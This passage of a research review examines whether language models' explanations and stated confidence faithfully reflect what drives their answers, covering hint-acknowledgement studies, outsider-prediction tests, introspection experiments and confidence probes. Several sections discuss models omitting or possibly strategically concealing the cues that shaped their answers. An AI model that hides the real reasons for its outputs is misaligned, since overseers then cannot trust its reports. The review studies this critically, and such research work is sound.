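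Some omissions may be due to chance, since a model might give different reasons each time it explains an answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) generated 128 explanations per question and estimated how often at least one out of *k* would acknowledge the hint. For a hint attributed to a professor, the rate for gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, rose to nearly 90% with 16 explanations. The paper takes this as a sign that many single explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. For hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, more explanations made little difference.

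The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds, because even if each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time. The model can disclose the hint, but someone who reads a single explanation would usually not see it mentioned.

### Omission, inability and strategy

To establish that an explanation omits something important, researchers need only show that the cue changed the answer and that the explanation doesn't credit it. This evidence doesn't show why the explanation omits the cue.

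The model may be unable to report the influence. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tries to test this by asking the model afterward whether it noticed any hints and whether they influenced its reasoning. If the model then says it saw the hint, the paper classifies the original omission as deliberate. That doesn't follow, because the hint is still in the conversation and the model can find it by rereading once it is asked about hints. Finding a hint also doesn't show that the model can tell whether the hint affected its answer.

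A better test would ask the follow-up question in two sets of conversations that both contain a hint. The hint would have changed the model's answer in only one of the sets. If the model reports an influence equally often in both, its reports don't track the influence. That would be evidence that the model can't report the influence accurately, at least when asked this way. The researchers should also try other wordings and give the model examples of good answers, since a model that fails with one question may succeed with another.

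*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts the influence into the model's own reasoning trace, where it is easier to find. One inserted passage argues for leaving Einstein out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The inserted reasoning affected what the models wrote, but they generally did not disclose its influence. The model wouldn't need to inspect its activations to find the reason, because it is written in the trace. However, some chat systems delete earlier reasoning before the next turn, so the model can't reread it.

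To show that a model omits information strategically, we would need evidence that the omission depends on the negative consequences of disclosure. The gap between traces and final answers is some evidence of strategy, but final answers are also shorter, and developers may have trained the model to leave out details that users don't normally want. *Lie to Me* found that models were less likely to acknowledge hints based on social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules. If the models were mainly concealing misconduct, we might expect the opposite.

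Option grants are a useful comparison because the wording changed when the managers' interests did. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model by keeping the question, the cue and the required length the same, and changing only whether the instructions allow the model to use the cue. If the model follows the cue equally often in both cases but credits it only when using it is allowed, inability to report the cue is no longer a good explanation for the omission. The model may still have learned this pattern from examples, without anything like a plan to deceive. Training a model against a reader of its explanations can also change those explanations, so researchers would have to repeat the test on each new version.

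## What a model's explanation adds beyond an outsider's guess

An explanation that omits a cue may still help a reader predict what the model will do next. But an explanation can be sensible and contain nothing specific to the model that wrote it. If a model predicts that an employee will quit and gives the low salary as the reason, anyone who had seen the employee's profile and the prediction might have guessed the same reason. Researchers can test for this by comparing the explanation with an *outsider baseline*, which is what someone else would write or predict from the same material. This baseline is harder to beat than a vacuous explanation, because an outsider can think of plausible reasons for the answer.

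### Answers a chatbot could have given

Bai, Boyson and colleagues (2024), in *Executives vs. Chatbots*, used this baseline to look for new information in earnings calls. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each analyst's question as a top executive would. The chatbot received a summary of the prepared remarks, the analysts' earlier questions and summaries of the executives' earlier answers, which gave it roughly the information a listener would have had at that point. It also received a cutoff date to discourage it from using later events. The researchers then measured how similar its answer was in meaning to the executive's and subtracted the similarity from 1. A similarity of 0.7 gives a difference of 0.3, which is close to the average they found using BERT to measure similarity.

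Klement's *Using AI in an earnings call* quotes a manager's boilerplate answer to an analyst who asked whether bidding for automotive work was improving. The manager said that automotive had "been improving significantly" and that the company was still bidding for several projects. The chatbot also described a steady improvement, so an investor who heard only the chatbot would have missed little. In another pair of answers, from Bai and colleagues, an executive compared the changes in July, August and September with their ten-year averages and attributed September's 7.3% jump to heavier shipments, while the chatbot said that the company's IT group was "very focused on that".

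Alpha Architect, an investment firm that summarized the paper, reports results from 104,932 calls from 2004 to 2020. When executives' answers differed more from the chatbot's, investors traded more, share prices moved more and the shares were more liquid. Analysts' forecasts after the call were also more accurate and closer together. *Executives vs. Chatbots* also found that managers were more likely to give guidance on future results when the differences were larger. Klement mentions a 14.6% increase in trading volume but doesn't say how large a difference in answers it corresponds to, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

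Larger differences were also more common with good news and were followed by higher earnings growth. Yi Cao, one of the paper's co-authors, suggests in *A.I. and Earnings Calls* (2023) that executives can use boilerplate as cover when the outlook is unclear, but will describe a clear path ahead in detail. If so, an answer that a chatbot could have written is a mildly negative sign about the company's outlook, regardless of the answer's content.

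The shipment example shows a weakness in the measure. The executive's answer was full of facts, but the difference was large partly because the chatbot's guess was so bad. An executive who dodged the question with an anecdote would also have differed from the chatbot. The chatbot didn't receive the company's filings, and the summaries of the call may have dropped figures, so an executive who repeated a published number could appear to be saying something new. The results for trading and forecasts suggest that large differences contain information on average, but the measure can't show which part of an answer was useful. The ways of measuring similarity also agree only partly, with a correlation of 0.43 between scores from BERT and scores from word counts.

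### Predicting the answer to a similar question

With language models, researchers can check directly whether an explanation helps an outsider, because they can ask the model another question and see what it does. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, do this in four steps:

1. A *reference model*, whose explanations they want to test, reads a case, such as a description of a patient. It says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why.
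2. The researchers pick a similar case, usually one from the same dataset that differs in one or two features.
3. A *predictor*, which is another language model, sees both cases and the reference model's first answer. It predicts the reference model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The reference model answers the second case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

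The second case has to be close to the first, or the predictor would need to know how the model uses features that the explanation didn't mention. It should also be realistic, which researchers can ensure by picking real cases. Editing one feature at a time can create impossible patients, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

Mayne and colleagues then calculate the *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG):

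NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, the predictors were right 71.2% of the time without the explanation and 81.4% with it. The gain is 10.3 points (calculated before rounding) out of a possible 28.8, so the NSG is 35.6%. An NSG of 100% would mean that every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative NSG means that the explanations made the predictions worse.

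The experiment covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and employees who might quit. The explanations helped for every model when results were averaged over five predictors. NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%. Very small models gave less useful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend with model size.

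The gain from reading the explanation depends on the predictor. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash already predicted 78% to 79% of answers correctly without the explanation, and reading it added about 5 points. The three weaker predictors started at 65% to 68% and gained 11 to 12 points. These figures imply an NSG of about 23% for the two stronger predictors and 33% to 36% for the others, so the difference remains after normalizing. The weaker predictors therefore got some information from the explanations that a better outsider could work out without them.

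Part of the gain also came from fewer false predictions of change. When the reference model gave the same answer to both cases, predictors wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. An explanation might reduce this error just by making the first answer sound firm, so it would be worth comparing the predictors with a rule that always predicts the same answer.

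Results also varied with the subject. Average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%, so its explanations made readers' predictions less accurate. In a separate test on questions about social stereotypes, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The low scores could mean that the models have worse insight into their moral and social judgements or that training taught them to give respectable reasons for these, but the scores alone can't show which.

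### Reasoning traces and final explanations

Mayne and colleagues also gave predictors the Qwen 3 models' reasoning traces in place of their final explanations. Predictors did better with the traces than with only the model's answer, but consistently worse than with the explanations. This is surprising because the studies of misleading cues found that traces disclosed the cues much more often than final answers did.

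The traces averaged 722 words. The explanations averaged 135 and were written in response to a prompt to include the most important factors. A limited reader may therefore learn less from a trace than from an explanation, even if the trace contains more information, as with a long company filing and a good summary. The trace is probably better for finding out whether a hint influenced an answer, but the short explanation seems to work better for predicting ordinary decisions about patients or employees.

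A model's stated confidence gave some indication of which explanations would help predictors more. Explanations given with high confidence raised predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 points for those given with low confidence. The accuracy of the model's answers doesn't explain this difference, since on these datasets the high-confidence answers were right 57% of the time and the low-confidence answers 68%. Perhaps models express confidence when one feature clearly decides the case, which makes their behaviour easier to predict even if that feature doesn't reliably indicate the correct answer. The pattern was consistent for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models but mixed for the smaller open ones.

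### Explanations that misled every reader

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened for about 5% to 15% of pairs across models, with rates of 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The label is too strong for some of these cases, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation. All five predictors may fail on a hard case with or without it. The reference model may also have answered inconsistently, though this is probably a smaller problem. Mayne and colleagues ran two models many times on the second cases to estimate the highest NSG possible for someone who knew each model's usual answer. It was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while each model's explanations achieved roughly 35%.

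In one example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue straight into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and gave a similar reason for the first. A reader who believed either explanation would have predicted the second choice wrongly.

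The answers suggest that gender decided both and that the explanations didn't disclose this, but each model answered each version only once. A model with almost no preference between two sets of four deaths could have switched by chance. Both models switched in the same direction, which is suspicious, but the researchers picked the example because it was striking. Running each version fifty times would show whether the switches were due to chance. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". That may be an accurate self-report, but NSG can't reflect that, because each predictor has to name one answer.

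To see what drives such failures, Mayne and colleagues compared how often explanations were highly misleading when a feature differed between the two cases and when it did not. The first rate divided by the second is the *relative risk*. If 9% of explanations are highly misleading when education changes and 6% when it stays the same, the relative risk of education is 1.5. For income predictions, education had a relative risk of about 1.4 in the paper's text but 1.60 in its chart. Occupation had a ratio of about 1.3, and race, sex and age had ratios of about 1.0. In the breast cancer data, radiation therapy had a ratio of 1.83, but the degree of malignancy, which affected the models' answers most, had a ratio near 1.

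This is some evidence against the idea that the explanations fail mainly because models conceal social bias. Models seem to have more trouble explaining how they use relevant but complicated features. Individual cases can differ from the average, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000. Its explanation called her executive job the dominant factor and mentioned the gender pay gap, but not her race or marital status. When the woman was black and divorced and everything else was the same, it predicted that she earned less. Because both features changed at once, the example doesn't show which of them mattered.

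### Swapping in another model's reasons

Any plausible explanation might help the predictor, so a gain in NSG doesn't show that the explanation contains anything specific to the reference model. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for three models from each family.

| Reference models | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference (points) |
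|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better than another model's in every family. The differences are statistically significant but small, at roughly 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. Another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the reference model.

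A model's explanation can still determine whether an outsider predicts its behavior correctly in a particular case. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman in an entry-level job would leave her company soon. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Sonnet 4.5 stressed that her salary and position were low for someone of her age and education. In the second case, the employee had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 expected her to stay, and Sonnet 4.5 expected her to leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer in the second case when they read that model's explanation, but predicted it incorrectly when they read the other model's.

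### What the advantage could come from

Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of privileged access, concluding that the explanations contain information nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the outsiders had very little information about the reference model. Each was explaining its own answer, which happened to match the reference model's, and had no reason to consider how the reference model makes decisions. An analyst who had seen GPT-5.2 judge two hundred other employees might have noticed that it gives a lot of weight to time at the company. A simple regression on those two hundred answers could also have revealed this.

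A model could also explain its decision better than an outsider can without observing anything about how it made that decision. Suppose GPT-5.2 learned in training that new employees often quit. This would affect both its prediction and the reasons it gave if someone later showed it the profile and the answer and asked for an explanation. The explanation would then reflect the model's general habits. Researchers could check this by substituting an explanation from a second run in which the model gave the same answer. If the substitute helped predictors just as much as the original, the original would contain information about the model but none about that particular run.

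General habits would also explain how a model can do well on this test and still fail to mention a misleading hint. When a hint has changed its answer, the model may give the reasons that usually lead it to such answers. Those reasons help a reader predict the model's ordinary decisions, but the reader can't learn from them that the hint had any effect.

The Gemma 3 models don't produce a separate reasoning trace, so their advantage can't come from rereading one. Mayne and colleagues call this evidence of an "introspection effect". But they randomized whether the model wrote its answer or its explanation first, and an explanation written first could influence the answer just as a reasoning trace does. Reporting the answer-first cases separately would make the evidence for introspection much clearer.

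*Looking Inward* (2024), an older experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues, gave the outsider a better chance by training it to predict another model's behaviour. They trained that other model to predict its own behaviour. If both relied only on this training data, the model predicting itself should have had no consistent advantage. But all the models predicted themselves more accurately than other models predicted them. The researchers trained models such as Llama 70B and GPT-4o to predict each other, so the result can't be due simply to one model being more capable.

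Even this advantage doesn't require a model to observe its own processing. When asked how it would reply to a question, a model can partly compute the reply and report it. Another model can't do the same, because its computation leads to different replies. This *self-simulation* uses something the outsider lacks, so it counts as privileged access in a broad sense. It is good for predicting behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the model gave an earlier answer, especially if the circumstances have changed since.

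*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its process is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who wants to know how a model will judge a second patient can usually ask it to judge that patient, which takes no more computation than asking it to explain its first judgement. For anyone with access to the model, the explanation therefore adds little to predicting a single known case. It is more useful when the reader doesn't yet know which cases will come up, or wants to know which features are worth changing.

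### Asking models about their temperature

Song and colleagues applied their standard to *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 2 makes them 75% and 25%, and lowering it to 0.5 makes them about 99% and 1%.

Comşa and Shanahan argued in 2025 that a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. Their example was a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues compare this to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the thermometer.

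To find out what the models' judgements of their own temperature depended on, Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures), at temperatures from 0 to 2. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The self-reports varied with the instructions in the prompt, which the reader already had.

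They then compared the models' self-reports with guesses by outsiders, using only sentences generated at clearly low or high temperatures. Each outsider was given the sentence and the kind of sentence the prompt had asked for. The models' self-reports were no more accurate than other models' guesses, and neither did better than chance.

The result undermines the elephant example, but temperature is an unusually hard state to report. The software applies it after the network has computed the probabilities, so the activations that produce a token contain no direct record of it. The model can only infer the temperature from the text already written. It could in principle do this better than an outsider, since it can compute how improbable that text was by its own predictions, but the models Song and colleagues tested in June 2025 didn't seem to use this advantage.

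In an earlier paper, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald tested something the network does compute. They asked models about language, for example whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than you would expect from another model with nearly identical knowledge. Using such a similar outsider makes the test demanding, because a model might have beaten a very different one simply by having learned different things about grammar.

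### Training models to explain themselves

The models in both of Song's studies had no special training in describing themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training helps, and whether a model learns to explain itself better than it learns to explain others. They kept a *target* model fixed and trained a copy of it, along with several other models, to explain the target. Because training changes the copy, the copy is explaining its earlier version rather than its current one.

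In one task, an explainer received a direction from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and had to describe which inputs activate it. If the direction responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The directions used in training came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a method that breaks activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. The second column of the table shows how well the descriptions matched existing labels for directions the explainer hadn't seen. The third column covers complete activations, which have no labels. Another model used the description to guess where in a text the activation would be strong, and the score is the correlation between its guesses and the actual strength. Both scores are out of 100.

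| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Match with labels | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random translation | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known direction | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five | 40.1 | 43.3 |

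Li and colleagues conclude that privileged access improves explanations, but Llama 3 8B, an earlier model, explained the target about as well as the target's own copy did. An explainer's success seems to depend on how similar its activations are to the target's. The 70B model is far more capable, but its activations contain a different number of values, so the target's activations have to pass through a translation layer first. The 70B model did poorly when that layer started out random, but its score on complete activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers first trained the layer to match the two models' activations.

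Similarity between the model and the outsider may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. Song, Hu and Mahowald found no advantage when they compared models with nearly identical outsiders, while Mayne and colleagues found a small one using only outsiders from other families. Swapping explanations between Qwen 3 14B and Qwen 3 32B could show how much of the advantage belongs to the individual model and how much to the family. The difference matters to developers because an outsider that works as well as the model itself could check the model's explanations.

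Li and colleagues' copy of the target also needed fewer examples to learn. With 0.8% of the training data, it reached 71% of its final score for matching labels, while Qwen 3 8B reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than the copy's. So even when an outsider could eventually learn to explain a model, starting from the model itself may require far fewer examples.

In the other two tasks, the explainer had to predict the effect of interfering with the target, which was now Qwen 3 8B. In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of" but replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the model's answer changes, and to what. The trained copy of Qwen got both parts right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama 3.1 8B and 5.0% for Qwen without training.

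The last task used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B" and asked what the target would have answered without it. The trained copy was right 83.4% of the time, Llama 58.1%, and the untrained Qwen only 8.9%. The untrained Qwen said that removing the hint would change the answer in 8.6% of cases, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that the hint changed about half of the answers. Its reports on the hint's influence were close to boilerplate, like the explanations that left out an expert's supposed choice. The trained copy's results show that a model can learn to give far more informative reports.

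The 25-point gap between the two trained explainers is much larger than any of the advantages in Mayne and colleagues' swap, and self-simulation would explain it well. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself, whereas Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. The copy may therefore have learned to answer the question twice, without learning to detect the hint's effect on its own processing. For this task, the distinction hardly matters to a user, who gets the right information either way. It would matter for an influence that the copy can't find in the text and ignore, such as a change someone made directly to the target's activations.

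## Stated confidence compared with token probabilities and probes

A statement of confidence is a single number or label, whereas an explanation can contain many claims. Researchers can therefore put stated confidence in the same regression as the model's token probabilities and measure what each adds to the other. Kumaran (2026) did this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* for two outcomes, whether the model's answer was right and whether the model later kept it.

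### A rating followed by a decision

In the first stage, a model answered a multiple-choice question. In a separate call, it saw its answer and rated how likely that answer was to be right, using one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100. In the second stage, it saw the question and its answer again, and chose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The model had not been told about this choice when it gave its rating.

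The measured signal was the probability that the model assigned to the option it chose. Kumaran used separate questions to rescale these probabilities so that they roughly matched how often the answers were right. The main experiment tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all without a reasoning trace. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Kumaran converted to multiple choice with four options, and MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options.

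The *decision-truth gap* compares how well a signal predicts the two outcomes:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the labelled ratings had an AUROC of 0.80 for abstention but only 0.53 for correctness, which is barely better than guessing. The gap between the two (abstention minus correctness) was 0.26 before rounding. Log-probability had an AUROC of 0.62 for abstention and 0.66 for correctness, a gap of −0.04. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, the median gap was 0.13 for labelled ratings and 0.02 for log-probability. It was 0.20 for numerical ratings, excluding one combination in which over 98% of the ratings were 100.

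The models' decisions about whether to answer or abstain were a poor guide to correctness, so a confidence rating can predict those decisions without predicting correctness. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 abstained on 14% of the questions it would have answered correctly and 17% of those it would have answered incorrectly. GPT-4o separated the two better, at 65% and 85%, but only by withholding most of its correct answers.

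### Much about the decision, little about the answer

Kumaran then fitted logistic regressions with every combination of the three signals. For a yes/no outcome, Kumaran measures explained variance as the fraction of the uncertainty, in bits, that the regression removes. A signal's *unique variance* is how much explained variance the full regression loses without that signal. The *shared variance* is the rest of the explained variance, which more than one signal can explain.

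The table shows the results for SimpleQA. The four middle columns are percentages of the explained variance, and the last column is the explained variance itself.

| Model | Outcome | Label only | Number only | Log-probability only | Shared | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Correctness | 4.3 | 2.6 | 72.4 | 20.7 | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 | Abstention | 28.8 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 50.6 | 38.9% |
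| Gemma 4 | Correctness | 3.2 | 0.2 | 86.7 | 9.9 | 6.3% |
| Gemma 4 | Abstention | 59.1 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 37.0 | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | Correctness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 81.8 | 17.8 | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | Abstention | 6.7 | 16.4 | 21.3 | 55.6 | 43.8% |
| Qwen 3 | Correctness | 2.0 | 0.2 | 79.3 | 18.5 | 12.8% |
| Qwen 3 | Abstention | 1.2 | 63.6 | 0.5 | 34.7 | 39.7% |

With MMLU-Pro included, log-probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variance in correctness, while a verbal rating alone accounted for a median of about 2%. For abstention, the stronger of the two verbal ratings had a median unique share of the explained variance of 34%, compared with 11% for log-probability.

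The same self-report can add a lot of information about one outcome and almost none about another. Gemma 4's labels removed about 24% of the uncertainty about its decision that was left after accounting for the other variables in the regression, or roughly 0.15 bits per question. They removed 0.2% of the remaining uncertainty about correctness, or about 0.002 bits per question.

Log-probability's large shares for correctness are shares of a small total, because all three signals together left at least 78% of the uncertainty about correctness in every combination. The ratings may also add somewhat more than their unique shares suggest, because the table counts information that the label and the number both contain as shared, even when log-probability lacks it. GPT-4o is an exception to the pattern for abstention, because log-probability had a larger unique share than either rating.

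### Even an honest estimate can have a gap

Stated confidence can be a good estimate of correctness even when the gap is large. Suppose a model states confidence of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% equally often, and exactly that share of its answers is right at each level. It abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%. Its confidence is therefore lower for every answer it withholds than for any answer it gives, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.75, because some answers at 80% are wrong and some at 20% are right. The gap is 0.25, about as large as Gemma 4's, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

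To rule out this explanation, Kumaran fitted a line that predicts stated confidence from log-probability and kept the *residual*, the part of the rating that the line doesn't predict. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual should be noise and predict neither abstention nor correctness. If the rating also contains a separate readiness to commit, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness. For the labelled ratings, the residual had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness, which seems to fit the second account.

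However, the first account can produce the same result. In both of Kumaran's accounts, the model abstains when its stated confidence falls below a threshold, so any noise in the rating also affects the decision. If noise lowers a rating from 55% to 45%, and this takes it below the threshold, the model abstains. The noise then predicts the abstention even though it is unrelated to correctness. The residual would be useless only if the model made a new estimate, with new noise, when it decided. That seems unlikely, because both calls show the model the same question and answer. If the model overrates a wrong answer because it is familiar, it will probably do so in both calls. The residual would then reflect a mistaken estimate of correctness rather than something separate from that estimate.

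The test does show that the residual contains little further evidence about correctness. Kumaran also points to combinations where the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, so that higher ratings went with worse answers. At least some of this is an artefact of the method. The lowest value, 0.215, comes from the case in which Gemma 4 stated 100 for over 98% of questions, and a nearly constant rating can't contain that much information. Subtracting a line that rises with log-probability from a constant leaves a residual that falls as log-probability rises, so it ranks the answers by log-probability in reverse. The same thing can happen to a lesser degree whenever many answers get the same label. This artefact would make the residual worse at predicting abstention, so the abstention result is more reliable.

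A better test would tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer before asking for its confidence. A larger penalty should make the model less likely to commit to an answer but shouldn't change its estimate of whether the answer is right. The test would need a model that responds to such penalties, and many don't. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that larger penalties had a negligible effect on how often models abstained, even though their stated confidence was informative.

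### The state just after the answer

A model could compute its confidence only when asked, or compute it as it finishes the answer and retrieve it later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. When they replaced the activations at the token just after a high-confidence answer with those from the same position in a low-confidence case, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence cases had no comparable effect.

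They also blocked the model from using particular earlier tokens when it produced the rating. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. About 21% changed when they blocked the token just after the answer. This effect appeared only with a very short prompt, perhaps because in a longer one the information could travel through the many tokens between the answer and the rating.

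Activations at this token explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures of token log-probability together explained 10%. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than token log-probability.

Kumaran trained two probes at the same position, using activations recorded before the model had seen anything about abstaining. In Gemma 4, the probe for the later decision to abstain or answer reached an AUROC of 0.94, about 0.12 more than the two ratings and log-probability achieved together. The probe for correctness reached only 0.66, about the same as those three signals did for correctness. At the last token of the question, before the answer, the decision probe reached just 0.68. Kumaran does not report combining the decision probe with the ratings, so it is unclear whether the ratings would add anything to it, though a score of 0.94 leaves little room for improvement.

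Kumaran also used steering to test whether this state affects the decision. The steering direction ran from low to high stated confidence, with the component it shared with a similar direction for log-probability removed. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because it already abstained on only about 15% of questions. This is evidence that the model's decision depends on something linked to its stated confidence and distinct from log-probability. It doesn't settle whether that something is a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness, since changing either should change the decision.

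### Reasoning models and easier questions

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, and added two harder sets of questions. The decision-truth gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16.

For correctness, however, stated confidence had the larger unique share of the explained variance in six of the seven combinations where log-probabilities were available. This is partly because log-probability is a weaker baseline for reasoning models, which have often settled on an answer by the time researchers can measure log-probability. Kumaran, for example, tested Qwen 3 235B on MMLU-Pro with and without reasoning. The model's log-probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71 without reasoning and 0.54 with it, while the AUROC of its labelled confidence rose from 0.65 to 0.69.

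How well stated confidence predicts correctness also depends on the questions. Gemma 3's labelled confidence had an AUROC for correctness of only 0.56 on SimpleQA, but Kumaran and colleagues measured 0.71 for the same model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where log-probability reached 0.75. SimpleQA is designed to be difficult, and in about three-quarters of its errors there, Gemma 3 chose a wrong option that closely resembled the right one. The SimpleQA result therefore doesn't show that stated confidence is a poor predictor of correctness in general, even for Gemma 3.

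### Probes against stated confidence

Probes usually predict correctness better than stated confidence does. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested five open models on factual, mathematical and logical questions. The best probes had AUROCs 0.05 to 0.15 higher than the models' stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports calibration error, the average difference between the probability given and how often the answer was right, of 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for the forecasting model's stated probabilities. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time.

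These are relative comparisons, so they don't show what stated confidence would add to the probe. The probe also has an advantage because researchers train it on answers already marked right or wrong.

A low calibration error can also be misleading. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three signals on 842 questions, using Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters. Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error, 0.037, compared with 0.050 for a probe and 0.070 for how often ten sampled answers agreed. But agreement was twice as good as stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the probe was 1.6 times as good. Stated confidence had stayed close to the average success rate, which can keep calibration error low without showing which answers are right.

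The probe's advantage may come from recognizing hard questions. Ghosh and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, a simple classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the signal first appeared. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, though they could separate right and wrong answers to the same question. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), by contrast, the wording and length of the question and answer were almost useless for predicting whether a model's second attempt would be right, and added nothing to a baseline that included stated confidence.

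In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on the correctness of models' first answers and then followed its score as the conversation continued. With Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose when the model switched to the right answer, but also when it kept a wrong one. The probe seemed to follow whichever answer the model settled on, much as stated confidence did in Kumaran's experiment. Results with Llama-3-8B gave some support for this, but the pattern did not hold on new questions for four other models.

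In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models contain good information about their accuracy but fail to express it. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, one direction in the activations predicted how often the model would get a question right, and a nearly perpendicular direction predicted its stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) similarly traces much of models' overconfidence to a small set of components whose activity depends little on whether the answer is right.

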